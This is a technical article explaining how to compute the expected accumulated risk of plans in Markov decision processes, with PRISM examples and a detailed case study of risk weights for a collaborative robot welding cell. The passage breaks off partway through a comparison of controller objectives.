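# Measuring the accumulated risk of a plan with action rewards in Markov decision processes

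## How a Markov decision process adds up risk

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that makes a series of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. For example, a mobile robot crossing an office building chooses a direction, but a person in the corridor or a slipping wheel may keep it from arriving. Planners use MDPs to find good rules for choosing actions before the system runs. If the modeller assigns a number to each action, standard algorithms can compute the total that a rule will accumulate on average. The number often represents time or energy, but it can also represent risk, in which case the total measures how much danger the whole plan takes on.

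Much of the software for this comes from probabilistic model checking, whose tools compute probabilities and expected totals from a model, exactly or to a set precision. Costs and rewards were already familiar from older work on Markov models. According to the survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), adopting them in model checking let modellers reason about quantities such as power consumption and address scheduling and planning problems.

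### States, actions, policies and rewards

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define an MDP by a finite set of states with one starting state, a finite set of actions, and a transition function. For each state and each action available there, the function gives a probability distribution over the next state. Their example is a robot on a grid of six cells. In one cell it can move east or southeast; if it chooses east, it gets there with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4. Labels mark the goal and hazard cells.

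"Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. Anything from the past that still matters must therefore be part of the state. For example, if a worker who stood near the machine a minute ago is probably still there, the state must record that the worker was there.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, the choice can depend on the whole history of the run and can be random. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, and a deterministic policy involves no randomness. Policies that are both memoryless and deterministic are enough for the most common questions, such as finding the smallest expected total on the way to a goal. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens, so every event has a definite probability and every total has a definite average.

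A reward structure is a table that assigns a non-negative number to states, or to actions taken in states. A model can have several, one for each quantity it tracks. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use two for their grid robot, one that adds 1 for every step and one that adds 1 for every visit to a hazard cell. PRISM, the most widely used probabilistic model checker, keeps the classical word "reward" even for quantities that should be kept low, as its manual page *Costs and rewards* explains. For risk, assigning numbers to actions usually works better than assigning them to states, because the danger in a state often depends on the action taken there. For example, a person standing next to a vehicle is in little danger while it stays parked.

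### From hazards to numbers

Safety engineers' vocabulary maps onto this model fairly well. *System Safety* (2012), a US Department of Defense standard for military equipment, defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an event that results in death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability.

The standard grades severity and probability by category. Severity runs from catastrophic, which covers a death or a loss of $10 million or more, down to negligible, which covers an injury that causes no lost working day or a loss under $100,000. Probability runs from frequent to improbable, generally below one in a million, with a separate level for hazards that the designers have eliminated. A matrix then assigns a risk level to each pair. For example, a catastrophic mishap of remote probability is rated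 Serious, and a critical mishap of the same probability is rated Medium.

Such labels rank hazards but can't be added together. The matrix doesn't define whether three Medium hazards amount to a Serious one, or whether meeting the same hazard twice is worse than meeting it once. An MDP needs a risk weight, which is a number added to the plan's total each time the system takes a given action while a given hazard is present. One way to make the weight meaningful is to multiply the chance of a mishap, given that hazard and action, by a score for its severity. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury scored at 10,000 gives a weight of 10. With these weights, a plan's expected accumulated risk is the total severity it should cause on average.

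The transition probabilities should account for the chance that the hazard is present. A modeller who also includes this chance in the weight counts it twice. The total risk differs from the failure probability, which is the chance that a run ever reaches a mishap.

### A cart that passes a person

In a small example, a cart makes two passes along an aisle. On each pass, a person is near with probability 0.2, independently of the other pass, and the cart can detect whether someone is there before it picks a speed. A fast pass earns 5 units of output and a slow one earns 3. If a person is near, a fast pass adds 10 units of risk and a slow one adds 3. Neither speed adds risk if nobody is near.

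If the cart always goes fast, its output is 10 and its expected risk is 2 × 0.2 × 10 = 4. If it always goes slow, its output is 6 and its expected risk is 2 × 0.2 × 3 = 1.2. If it slows down only when someone is near, it has an expected output of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6 per pass, or 9.2 in total, and the same expected risk of 1.2.

| Plan | Expected output | Expected accumulated risk |
|---|---|---|
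| Fast on both passes | 10 | 4 |
| Fast on one pass, slow on the other | 8 | 2.6 |
| Slow on both passes | 6 | 1.2 |
| Slow only when someone is near | 9.2 | 1.2 |

The top three rows are fixed sequences of actions, decided before the cart sets off. The last row is a policy that reacts to what happens during the run. It matches the safest fixed sequence on risk and earns over 50% more, because slowing down in an empty aisle reduces output without making the cart safer. No fixed sequence can do this, because the cart only finds out whether an aisle is empty during the run.

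The averages also don't show how much the totals vary between runs. The reacting policy averages 1.2, but no single run collects that amount. Instead, 64% of runs collect nothing, 32% collect 3 and 4% collect 6. Under the always-fast plan, the same shares of runs collect 0, 10 and 20. Two plans with equal averages can differ badly in their worst runs, so some planners use tail averages, which are means over only a given share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

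### The expected total and the backward recursion

For two passes a reader can list every possible run. For two hundred the number of runs is far beyond any computer, and a recursion does the work instead. Write $r(s,a)$ for the risk weight of action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability that state $s'$ follows. A policy $\sigma$ produces a run $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$ and its expected accumulated risk over $k$ steps is

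$$\mathbb{E}^{\sigma}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} r(s_i,a_i)\Big].$$

Now let $V_n(s)$ be the risk still to come, on average, when the system is in state $s$ with $n$ steps left. With no steps left there is nothing to come, so $V_0(s)=0$. Otherwise

$$V_n(s) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{n-1}(s'),$$

where $a$ is the action that the policy takes there. This is the Bellman recursion. It starts at the end of the run and works backwards, and each round costs only one pass over the states. To find the lowest total that any policy can reach, the algorithm tries every available action in each state and keeps the minimum:

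$$V_n(s) = \min_{a}\Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{n-1}(s')\Big].$$

If the cart always goes fast, the last pass adds a risk of 10 with a person near and 0 without, so the average before the cart looks is 2. Counting from one pass earlier, the risk is 10 + 2 = 12 with a person near and 0 + 2 = 2 without. The average is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, the same as before. If the cart instead picks the action with the lowest accumulated risk at each pass, the last pass adds 3 or 0, which averages to 0.6. The total from the first pass is then 3.6 or 0.6, which averages to 1.2.

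In that last calculation, fast and slow both carry zero risk when nobody is near, so a recursion that minimises only risk does not favour the fast cart. It may well return the policy that drives slowly through an empty aisle and earns 6, which is why people rarely want to minimise risk alone.

### Where the sum ends

The sum of risk over an endless run can be infinite, so the modeller has to set an end point or discount later risk, and this choice changes what the total means.

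The simplest device is a step limit. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a requirement that, under every possible policy, the grid robot enters the hazard cell at most 1.5 times on average in its first 20 steps. The recursion then runs for exactly 20 rounds. The best action may depend on how much time is left, according to teaching slides from the University of Washington, so the policy must keep track of time. Risk after step 20 isn't counted, so a policy that minimises risk within the limit may put off a dangerous job until the limit has passed.

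A task more naturally ends when the run first enters a goal state, where the total stops growing. The recursion sets $V$ to zero at goal states, and the same equation must hold at every other state, with $V$ on both sides. Model checkers usually solve it by value iteration, which repeats the backward step until the values settle. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. It counts 1 per round and computes the expected number of rounds until somebody wins, which is between 20.88 and 22.34, depending on the players' choices.

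Some runs may never reach the goal. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, describe two conventions for such runs. The standard one assigns them an infinite total, and the other adds up whatever they collect. PRISM follows the infinite convention. Under this convention, if a delivery robot breaks down permanently in one run out of a hundred, its expected risk until delivery is infinite, even if every weight in the model is tiny.

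The usual fix is to count every way of finishing as a goal, as Volk and colleagues do when they end the game at a win for either side. But if a breakdown ends the sum, a policy that minimises risk may lead a robot to break down early, because a wrecked robot adds no further risk. The breakdown therefore needs a weight greater than the risk that the remaining actions would have added.

Discounting keeps the run endless and shrinks later charges. A weight collected at step $i$, counting from zero, enters the sum multiplied by $d^i$, with $d$ between 0 and 1:

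$$\mathbb{E}^{\sigma}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} d^{\,i}\, r(s_i,a_i)\Big].$$

Discounting by a factor $d < 1$ per step keeps the total finite in a finite model. A smaller $d$ gives later steps less weight. This is easy to justify for money but harder for injuries. With $d = 0.9$, a weight of 10 at step 50 counts for about 0.05, although the person hit late in the shift is no less hurt. Discounting makes literal sense when the run has a constant chance $1-d$ of stopping at each step. According to MIT's course notes *Markov Decision Processes*, people usually leave out the discount in problems with a step limit.

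### How far to trust the computed figure

Value iteration gives an approximate result, and the tools let the user set its precision. When Volk and colleagues loosened the precision from the default of 0.000001 to 0.1, the computed chance of winning their board game dropped from 0.631 to 0.582. Bugs and rounding errors can also corrupt a result without warning.

Chatterjee and colleagues therefore had the model checker Storm produce, along with its answer, a certificate that a separate, formally verified program can check. To check an upper bound, the program takes the claimed value for every state and applies the backward step once more, with a maximum over actions. If no value rises, the claimed values are upper bounds on the true worst case, provided that every policy has some chance of reaching the goal from every state with a finite value. Without this condition, a loop that adds no risk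 and never reaches the goal could pass with a value of zero, even though its value under the standard convention is infinite. Checking certificates also helped the team find and fix bugs in their own implementation.

Errors in the assumed probabilities usually matter more than errors in the arithmetic, though. When Volk and colleagues let the probability of each die face vary by 1/36 around 1/6, the best achievable chance of winning ranged from 0.43 to 0.80, depending on whether the variation worked against the players or for them. The players' strategy has a much smaller effect. The cart's risk figures are just as sensitive to the assumed probabilities. If a person is near with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2, every risk figure in the table grows by half, and no certificate would reveal the error.

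### Putting risk and output together

Minimising risk alone can produce a pointlessly slow cart, so the problem must also account for output. One option is to maximise a single score, output minus $\lambda$ times risk, where $\lambda$ is an exchange rate that converts risk into units of output. When someone is near, a fast pass scores $5 - 10\lambda$ and a slow pass scores $3 - 3\lambda$. The two are equal at $\lambda = 2/7$, about 0.29. The best policy always goes fast below that rate and slows down for people above it. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.28 to 0.30 is therefore enough to make the cart slow down for a person in the aisle, so someone must be able to justify the choice of $\lambda$.

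A risk budget keeps risk and output separate by setting an upper limit on expected accumulated risk and maximising output within it. No policy for the cart meets a budget below 1.2, and a budget of 4 permits full speed throughout. With a budget of 2, the best policy goes fast past a person with probability 2/7 and slows down otherwise, which raises output to about 9.43. If random choices are forbidden, the cart can still reach 9.28 by speeding past someone on the second pass only if someone was also near on the first. A safety engineer would not write either rule, but both follow from the budget because it limits only the average risk, and maximising output uses up any risk the limit still allows.

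The analyst can also postpone the decision and compute the Pareto-optimal policies, those for which no other policy is better on one objective without being worse on another. Always going fast is Pareto-optimal, and so is slowing down only for people. Random mixtures of the two fill the line between them. Always going slow is not Pareto-optimal, because slowing down only for people produces more output at the same risk. The person who chooses can then see how much risk each further unit of output adds, and that the last 0.8 units of output add 2.8 units of risk.

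### Writing it in PRISM

The cart takes a few lines to model in PRISM's language. The variable `pass` counts completed passes, and `near` is 2 until the cart has looked, then 1 if a person is near and 0 if not.

```
mdp

module cart
  pass : [0..2] init 0;
  near : [0..2] init 2;
  [look] pass<2 & near=2 -> 0.2:(near'=1) + 0.8:(near'=0);
  [fast] pass<2 & near<2 -> (pass'=pass+1) & (near'=2);
  [slow] pass<2 & near<2 -> (pass'=pass+1) & (near'=2);
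  [stop] pass=2 -> true;
endmodule

rewards "risk"
  [fast] near=1 : 10;
  [slow] near=1 : 3;
endrewards

rewards "output"
  [fast] true : 5;
  [slow] true : 3;
endrewards
```

Each line of a reward structure gives an action in square brackets, then a condition on the state, then the reward. If several lines match, PRISM adds their rewards, so two hazards present at once add the sum of their weights to the risk unless the modeller writes a separate line for the combination. An action that matches no line adds nothing, so the total is the same whether a hazard is absent or the modeller forgot to include it.

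The queries use the operator `R`, with the name of the reward structure in braces. PRISM's *Reward-based properties* gives the forms for each way of ending the sum:

```
R{"risk"}min=? [ F pass=2 ]
R{"risk"}max=? [ F pass=2 ]
R{"risk"}min=? [ C<=4 ]
R{"risk"}min=? [ C{discount=0.9} ]
```

`F` adds up rewards until the condition holds, so the first two lines return 1.2 and 4. `C<=4` adds them up over four steps, which covers both passes here because looking and driving are separate steps. `C` adds them up over the whole run. Without a discount, that total is finite only if the run settles into states where rewards are zero, as the cart does after its second pass.

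PRISM requires accumulated rewards to be non-negative, but a single score that subtracts weighted risk from output can be negative. At $\lambda = 1$, driving fast past a person scores 5 − 10 = −5. The modeller can instead penalise each pass by 5 minus its output, plus $\lambda$ times its risk, and minimise the total. For the cart, this selects the same policies as maximising the score, because the number of passes is fixed.

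Budgets and Pareto curves use the keyword `multi`, which PRISM's *Multi-objective properties* documents:

```
multi(R{"output"}max=? [ C ], R{"risk"}<=2 [ C ])
multi(R{"output"}max=? [ C ], R{"risk"}min=? [ C ])
```

The line with the bound gives the best output within a risk budget of 2, about 9.43. The line without one approximates the Pareto curve. These queries accept rewards on actions but not on states. Inside `multi`, it is enough for one policy to meet the bound. Outside `multi`, the property `R{"risk"}<=2 [ F pass=2 ]` is true only if every policy stays within the limit, so it is false for the cart, which accumulates a risk of 4 if it always goes fast.

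## A robot welding cell: from hazard list to risk weights

The cart's risk weights of 10 and 3 were made up for the example. For a real machine, engineers have to derive the weights from a safety analysis. Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) did this for a manufacturing cell at a UK company in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*. They modelled the cell as an MDP to design its safety controller, the software that detects a hazard and then slows, stops or restarts the machines.

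### The cell and its hazards

An operator places a workpiece on a workbench. A robot arm carries it to a spot welder inside a safeguarded area, where the arm and welder work together to weld it. The arm then returns the finished piece to the bench, and the operator replaces it with the next one. A light barrier detects when someone reaches across the workbench, and a range finder with a rotating laser beam measures how close a person is to the welder. Either sensor can trigger an emergency stop.

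Stopping everything is safe but slow. ISO 15066, a specification for collaborative robots, recommends four gentler safety modes. In a monitored stop, the robot stays powered but doesn't move while a person shares its space. In hand-guided operation, it moves only when the operator pushes it. Speed and separation monitoring adjusts the robot's speed to the person's distance, and power and force limiting caps how hard the robot can hit.

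The safety analysis lists three accidents: the arm collides harshly with the operator, the arm touches the operator, or welding sparks burn the operator. It also lists four situations that can lead to them, each with a required response.

| Code | Situation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| HRW | Operator and robot use the workbench at the same time | Monitored stop |
| HW | Operator reaches into the workbench while the robot is away | Power and force limiting when the robot brings a workpiece |
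| HS | Operator is in the safeguarded area while the robot moves or the welder runs | Welder off, speed and separation monitoring |
| HC | Operator is close to the welding spot while robot and welder work | Welder off, monitored stop |

HC, "human close", is the most instructive of the four, because both the sparks and the arm can injure someone standing there.

### Origins in automated driving

The cell model extends "risk structures", a notation from Gleirscher's *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* (2017). *From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2018) applied risk structures to a road vehicle with an autopilot. In that model, each hazard is in an inactive, active, mitigated or mishap phase, and the vehicle's risk state is the combination of its hazards' phases. An action that worsens this state is called an endangerment, and one that improves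 it is called a mitigation.

Gleirscher and Kugele graded each mishap as marginal, critical or fatal. They calculated a state's risk priority by combining the probability of reaching a mishap with the severity of the mildest mishap reachable from that state, so the risk priority is a lower bound. Because the severity grades aren't numbers, they defined operators for comparing them and for combining them with a probability.

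By the time of a talk in Toulouse, Gleirscher (2019) was writing hazard lists in the language of YAP, a research tool for risk modelling. The list for driving starts with "increased collision risk", followed by "on collision course", an inevitable collision and an actual collision. In the welding cell, engineers use the same phases but also give every action a number, and PRISM can add up these numbers.

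### A hazard as a risk factor

Gleirscher (2020) explains the encoding in *YAP*. The engineers divide the work into activities: off, idle, exchanging a workpiece and welding. For each activity they list what can go wrong, for example through a hazard and operability study, in which a team systematically checks possible deviations from the plan. Each entry becomes a risk factor, a small state machine with four phases.

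HC starts inactive. If the operator walks up to the running welder, an endangerment event makes HC active. The controller can then stop the machines and signal the operator to leave, which moves HC to the mitigated phase. Once the operator has gone, work resumes and HC becomes inactive again. If the controller acts too late or the sensor fails to detect the operator, HC may instead enter its mishap phase. An alleviation event then represents any measure that limits the damage, such as an emergency call.

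The entry for HC also lists the condition under which the hazard exists, the sensor that detects it, the available responses, and the action during which a mishap may occur. In both 2020 papers, this action is the operator's exit and the severity is class 5. The probability is 0.2 in the cell paper and 0.05 in the YAP paper. Gleirscher and Calinescu could not collect data from an industrial application, so they made best guesses.

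Factors can depend on each other. For example, the arm can touch the operator only if at least one of HRW, HS and HC has occurred. Seven factors with four phases each would allow 16,384 combinations, but the largest cell model has only 122 relevant ones.

### Weights for each action and hazard

The engineers next write a table with one row per action and one column per hazard. Each cell of the table holds a risk weight, and YAP adds a guard, the condition on the state that makes the weight count only while the hazard is present. For HC, Gleirscher and Calinescu print entries that amount to the following, with the guard shortened:

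```
formula HC = RCE_HC | CE_HC;

rewards "risk_HC"
  [r_moveToWelder]     HC : 5;
  [rw_weldStep]        HC : 10;
  [h_approachWeldSpot] HC : 7;
  [h_exitPlant]        HC & notif=leaveArea : 2;
endrewards
```

The prefix `r` marks an action of the robot, `rw` a joint action of robot and welder, and `h` an action of the human. `RCE_HC` is true if the operator really is at the welding spot during welding. `CE_HC` is true if the range finder reports someone there. The operator's exit has a weight of 2, but only after a warning to leave.

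These weights are attached to actions, so the time a person spends beside the welder does not itself add to the plan's risk. A weld step adds 10 whether it lasts one second or twenty. Gleirscher and Calinescu note that rewards on states would model exposure more naturally, but they could not use them in PRISM's multi-objective queries.

In *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2021) refined the entries. For HC, moving the arm to the workbench in hand-guided mode now has a risk value of `0.4 * 5 * 9.0`, or 18. The middle number is the action's weight from the table. The first number depends on the safety mode. It is 0.4 in hand-guided operation and 0.6 under power and force limiting, where the same weight would give 27.

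The 9.0 is most likely the severity of an HC mishap. It is the same in every printed HC entry, whatever the action or mode, and YAP writes severity as a decimal elsewhere, turning class 5 into 5.0. It could also be a scaling factor for the hazard, since the paper's formula for total risk multiplies each hazard's sum by such a factor. Under either reading, it doesn't affect a comparison of policies on HC risk alone, because it multiplies every policy's HC risk equally, but it does set how much HC counts when its risk is added to that of other hazards.

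The full charge for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$r(s,a) = \sum_{f} c_f \; m(s) \; w_f(a) \; g_f(s),$$

where $w_f(a)$ is the action's weight for hazard $f$, $m(s)$ the multiplier for the current safety mode, and $c_f$ the constant for the hazard. The guard $g_f(s)$ is 1 if the hazard is present and 0 if not.

Hazards can overlap in this sum. Anyone at the welding spot is also inside the safeguarded area, so HS is present whenever HC is. In the 2021 table, moving the arm to the workbench has a weight of 5 for HC and 9 for HS. With the other factors at 1, the movement adds a risk of 14 while the operator stands at the welder and 9 while they stand elsewhere in the area. The HC column should therefore hold only the extra risk of being near the welder, because entering the whole risk there would count part of it twice.

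### Adding up a sequence by hand

Suppose the welder is running and the operator walks up to it. The arm then brings a workpiece and performs a weld step. The controller issues a warning but keeps the machines on, and the operator leaves. The 2020 weights give the following sum for HC.

| Action | Weight | HC present beforehand? | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approaches the welding spot | 7 | No | 0 |
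| Arm moves to the welder | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Arm and welder perform a weld step | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| Operator leaves after the warning | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Total | | | 17 |

The total differs from 24, the sum of the weights, because the operator's approach creates the hazard but starts in a state without it. PRISM checks the guard before the action takes effect, so the weight of 7 applies only if the range finder already detects someone close. An engineer who wants to add risk for the approach itself needs a guard that describes the state before the step, such as "the welder is running and the operator is in the cell".

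If the controller switches off the welder before the arm arrives, the hazard ends and later actions add no risk. Without a controller, the expected total risk for the whole cell is 291 units over the period the 2021 paper considers.

### Matrices for changes between activities and modes

YAP also needs to know which activities and modes are safer than others, so that the controller doesn't respond to one hazard by increasing another risk. The engineers supply this in risk gradient matrices, which hold only the expected change in risk between two activities or two modes. A positive number means that the change makes the cell safer. The matrix for activities is:

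| From / to | Off | Idle | Exchange | Welding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| Idle | 1 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Exchange | 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Welding | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The engineers fill in the lower left half of the matrix, and YAP mirrors it with the opposite sign. Moving from welding to exchanging a workpiece improves the risk level by 2, and moving back worsens it by 2. The matrix for safety modes works the same way. For example, switching from a monitored stop to speed and separation monitoring worsens the level by 2.

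When a hazard requires a mitigation, the controller switches to the requested mode only if the gradient is zero or positive. For example, if the cell is already in a protective emergency stop when HRW requires a monitored stop, the change has a gradient of −1, so the controller keeps the emergency stop. Resumptions use the opposite sign, since returning to normal work usually raises risk.

Gleirscher preferred relative judgements here because engineers often don't know how risky a mode is in absolute terms. A mode's risk depends on everything that might happen in it, whereas a single action is narrow enough to score on a common scale. Gleirscher and colleagues add that comparing the danger of two modes, erring on the side of caution, is easier than supplying accurate numbers. They built the model to depend more on such comparisons than on exact values.

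The printed matrices are more regular than the method requires. If off, idle, exchange and welding are assigned the levels 0, 1, 3 and 5, every entry equals the row's level minus the column's level. The mode matrix can also be reduced to one level per mode. Mirroring alone doesn't guarantee this regularity. If an engineer rated the change from welding to idle as 4, from idle to off as 1, and from welding directly to off as 3, the mirrored matrix would still be valid, but stopping in two steps would appear to remove more risk than stopping in one.

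The gradients can't replace the weights, because over a run they add up to the level at the start minus the level at the end. A cycle that begins and ends with the cell off therefore totals zero, however long the welder ran beside a person. The gradients also don't fully agree with the mode multipliers. Hand-guided operation and power and force limiting are equally risky in the matrix, but their multipliers of 0.4 and 0.6 make the same action 50% riskier under power and force limiting.

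### Charging for mishaps that don't happen

Besides the risk weights, YAP generates a reward for the severity of a mishap. In the YAP paper, an operator who leaves while HC is active has a 5% chance of a mishap of severity 5. The generated reward adds 5 for every such exit, because PRISM attaches a reward to an action and adds it whatever the outcome. The expected severity of an exit is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.25, so the reward is 20 times too high.

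Gleirscher acknowledges this drawback. One remedy is to insert a state between the action and its result and add 5 to the accumulated risk only on the branch with the mishap. Gleirscher decided against it because each use would double the number of states.

A cheaper remedy is to charge 0.25 for the exit. Let $R(s,a,s')$ be the harm that occurs if action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. With $n$ steps left, the expected harm still to come is

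$$V_n(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + V_{n-1}(s')\big].$$

Splitting the sum gives

$$V_n(s) = \underbrace{\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s')}_{r(s,a)} + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{n-1}(s').$$

This is the Bellman recursion from the previous section, with each action's average harm as its weight. Using probability times severity as the weight therefore gives the correct expected total harm for every policy, without extra states.

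Suppose an operator leaves ten times with HC active. YAP's guard stops the charges after the first HC mishap. The chance of a mishap is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so the expected severity is about 2.0. The generated line gives about 40.

The error can change the ranking of policies when mishaps have different probabilities. If the probabilities were all equal, it would only rescale the risk values. In the YAP paper, placing a workpiece while HRW is active has a 0.01 probability of causing a mishap. If that mishap also had severity 5, two placements would have an expected severity of about 0.10, well below the 0.25 of one exit. The generated rewards would total 10 for the two placements and 5 for the exit, so minimising them would favour the more dangerous option.

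The problem also affects risk budgets. With a limit of 1 on expected severity, an engineer using HC would rule out a single exit, even though four exits together stay within the limit.

The remedy without the extra state corrects only the average. In reality, 95% of runs with one dangerous exit cause no harm and 5% cause harm of 5. The repaired model assigns 0.25 to every such run, so its mean over the worst 5% of runs is 0.25 when it should be 5. The modeller still needs the extra state to study bad runs.

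This problem affects the weights in the `risk_HC` table less, because each weight is already meant to include how likely the action is to cause harm. Multiplying the weight of 10 for a weld step by a mishap probability would count that likelihood twice. But if 9.0 is a severity, the rest of the product, `0.4 * 5`, has to represent likelihood. It equals 2, which can't be a probability, so the total has no unit such as injuries per shift.

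### Adding up severity classes

Gleirscher describes severity 5 as an impact class that could mean "high". Such a class is only a rank, like the labels in the Department of Defense standard, but PRISM adds the ranks as if they were amounts.

Suppose one policy leads to one class-5 mishap and another leads to three class-2 mishaps. If each mishap is weighted by its class number, the totals are 5 and 6, so the first policy looks less risky. If the five classes are instead weighted 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the totals are 16 and 6, and the second policy looks less risky. Both scales keep the classes in the same order. The choice between the policies depends on whether a class-5 mishap is more than three times as bad as a class-2 mishap, which can't be determined from the order alone.

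Real classes can be much further apart. In the Department of Defense standard, the minimum financial loss for the highest class is 100 times the upper limit for the lowest class.

An engineer can check whether a comparison depends on the scale. Let $h(c)$ be the harm of class $c$, with $h(0)=0$, and let $N_c$ be the expected number of mishaps of class $c$ or higher. The expected total harm is

$$\sum_{c=1}^{5} \big[h(c)-h(c-1)\big]\,N_c.$$

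If one policy has no more mishaps than another at every threshold $N_c$, its total is no higher on any scale that increases with the class. In the example, the first policy has fewer mishaps of class 2 or higher but more of class 5, so the ranks alone don't determine which policy has the lower total.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) criticizes risk matrices for the same weakness. It argues that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that they can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, the ratings can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

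Even a two-by-two risk matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order. Let probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, split each at 0.5, and suppose that every hazard's probability is 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with both values at 0.375 is rated low, but its expected harm (probability times severity) is 0.14. A hazard with probability 0.65 and severity 0.1 is rated medium, but its expected harm is only 0.065. Under this assumption, every medium hazard carries less risk than every low one. A welding cell could well resemble this case if light contact with the arm is common and serious burns are rare.

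*The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) examined matrices from the oil and gas industry and showed that arbitrary design choices can change how risks are ranked.

Others have tried to improve risk matrices rather than abandon them. *Improving Risk Matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends logarithmic axes, on which each category covers a fixed multiple of the one below. *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (Duijm, 2015) accepts many of the weaknesses, gives advice on scales and colours, and presents a diagram with continuous scales as an alternative.

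These replies support the use of ranks in a matrix more than they support summing them. On logarithmic axes, adding a hazard's probability rank to its severity rank corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities, as a risk estimate requires. But adding the severity ranks of several mishaps corresponds to multiplying their harms, which makes no sense. The modeller therefore has to convert each class back into an amount of harm before PRISM adds them. With the doubling scale above, class $c$ becomes $2^{c-1}$.

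A team that uses a matrix to sort a list of hazards can recheck any surprising result. An optimiser uses every number as given and searches a huge set of policies for the one with the best score, so it is likely to find any policy that scores well only because of the scale. Relying on comparisons, as Gleirscher and colleagues do, suits the gradient matrices, where the controller uses only the sign of a change. It is less reliable for accumulated risk, which depends on the size of every weight.

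### True hazard or sensor report

The guard for HC combines the operator's real position with the range finder's report, and a weight counts if either is true. The alternatives would give different totals:

| Operator at the welder | Range finder reports it | Guard on true hazard | Guard on sensor | Guard on either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Charged | Charged | Charged |
| Yes | No | Charged | Not charged | Charged |
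| No | Yes | Not charged | Charged | Charged |

In the cell model, the range finder misses 5% of entries. Suppose that the controller always stops the machines in time when it detects the operator, so that no risk accumulates. If it doesn't detect them, the arm moves to the welder and performs a weld step, for a total risk of 15. The expected risk is 0.05 × 15 = 0.75. A guard that relies on the sensor would report zero, because risk accumulates only in runs where the sensor misses the operator. If the sensor missed half of all entries, the true risk would rise to 7.5 but the reported risk would still be zero, so a designer comparing sensors by reported risk would have no reason to buy the better one.

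Counting either condition avoids that error, but it adds risk for false alarms. If the range finder reports a person who isn't there, welding adds 10 to the plan's risk although it endangers nobody. This is cautious, but it also favours policies that avoid alarms even when doing so makes no one safer. A guard on the true hazard gives the right expected harm, provided the model describes both the operator's position and the sensor's mistakes.

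The controller must still rely on the sensor. PRISM computes policies from the full state of the model, so without restrictions it could find one that reacts to an operator no sensor has detected. YAP prevents this for mitigations by allowing them only after the sensor condition has activated the hazard.

Even the "true" condition can be wrong if the model's assumptions don't hold. The 2021 model assumes a single operator, so its formula for the real presence of HC is false whenever HRW is active, because someone at the workbench can't also be at the welder. Gleirscher and colleagues tested two operators in a detailed simulation of the cell. While one reached across the workbench, the other walked up to the active welder, and the controller neither detected nor mitigated the hazard. Because HRW was active, the guards for HC would also have added no risk for the second operator. The team notes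 that a cell with several operators would need revised risk and process models, for example without the dependencies between hazards that assume one person.

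## A robot welding cell: choosing between safety and output

The welding cell's risk weights show how dangerous each controller is, but the engineers also need to know how much work the cell does. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore gave each action of the robot, the welder and the operator a productivity value that depends on the safety mode. They also scored the controller's interventions. For example, if a person comes close to the active welder, an emergency stop has a disruption of 9 and an effort of 5.5, compared with 7.5 and 6.5 for a monitored stop. Louder or brighter alarms are a greater nuisance to the operator.

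### Queries for the model checker

The most direct query asks for the most productive policy within two limits. Gleirscher and Calinescu write it in logical notation, which corresponds to this line in PRISM:

```
multi(R{"prod"}max=? [ C ], R{"sev"}<=s [ C ], R{"risk"}<=r [ C ])
```

Here `r` is a risk budget and `s` is a limit on the expected severity of mishaps. As shown earlier, YAP's severity rewards are too high, so the effective limit is stricter than `s`.

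The engineers can also drop the limits and search for Pareto-optimal policies. Gleirscher and colleagues did this with EvoChecker, a tool that varies a model's parameters by evolutionary search. Over 30 steps, they looked for low risk, low nuisance, and high productivity relative to the controller's disruption and effort. Two of the resulting controllers have minimal risk and little nuisance but low productivity. Four others have little nuisance and medium risk and productivity. Controllers with little nuisance and high productivity tend to have high risk.

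If no controller meets the given limits, EvoChecker relaxes them and still returns a solution, so the engineer has to check the result against the original limits.

### Three objectives on seven models

In their 2020 experiment, Gleirscher and Calinescu built seven models of the cell, each with one more hazard or accident than the last. The largest has 21,670 states, and PRISM needed less than a minute for each query on it. They compared three objectives, none of which includes a risk budget:

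- The risk-reduction objective maximises the controller's potential to reduce risk, together with the probability of finishing a workpiece and a maintenance task. It serves as a stress test, because the controller has the most risk to reduce when the operator behaves badly.
- The output objective maximises productivity, together with the same probability of finishing.
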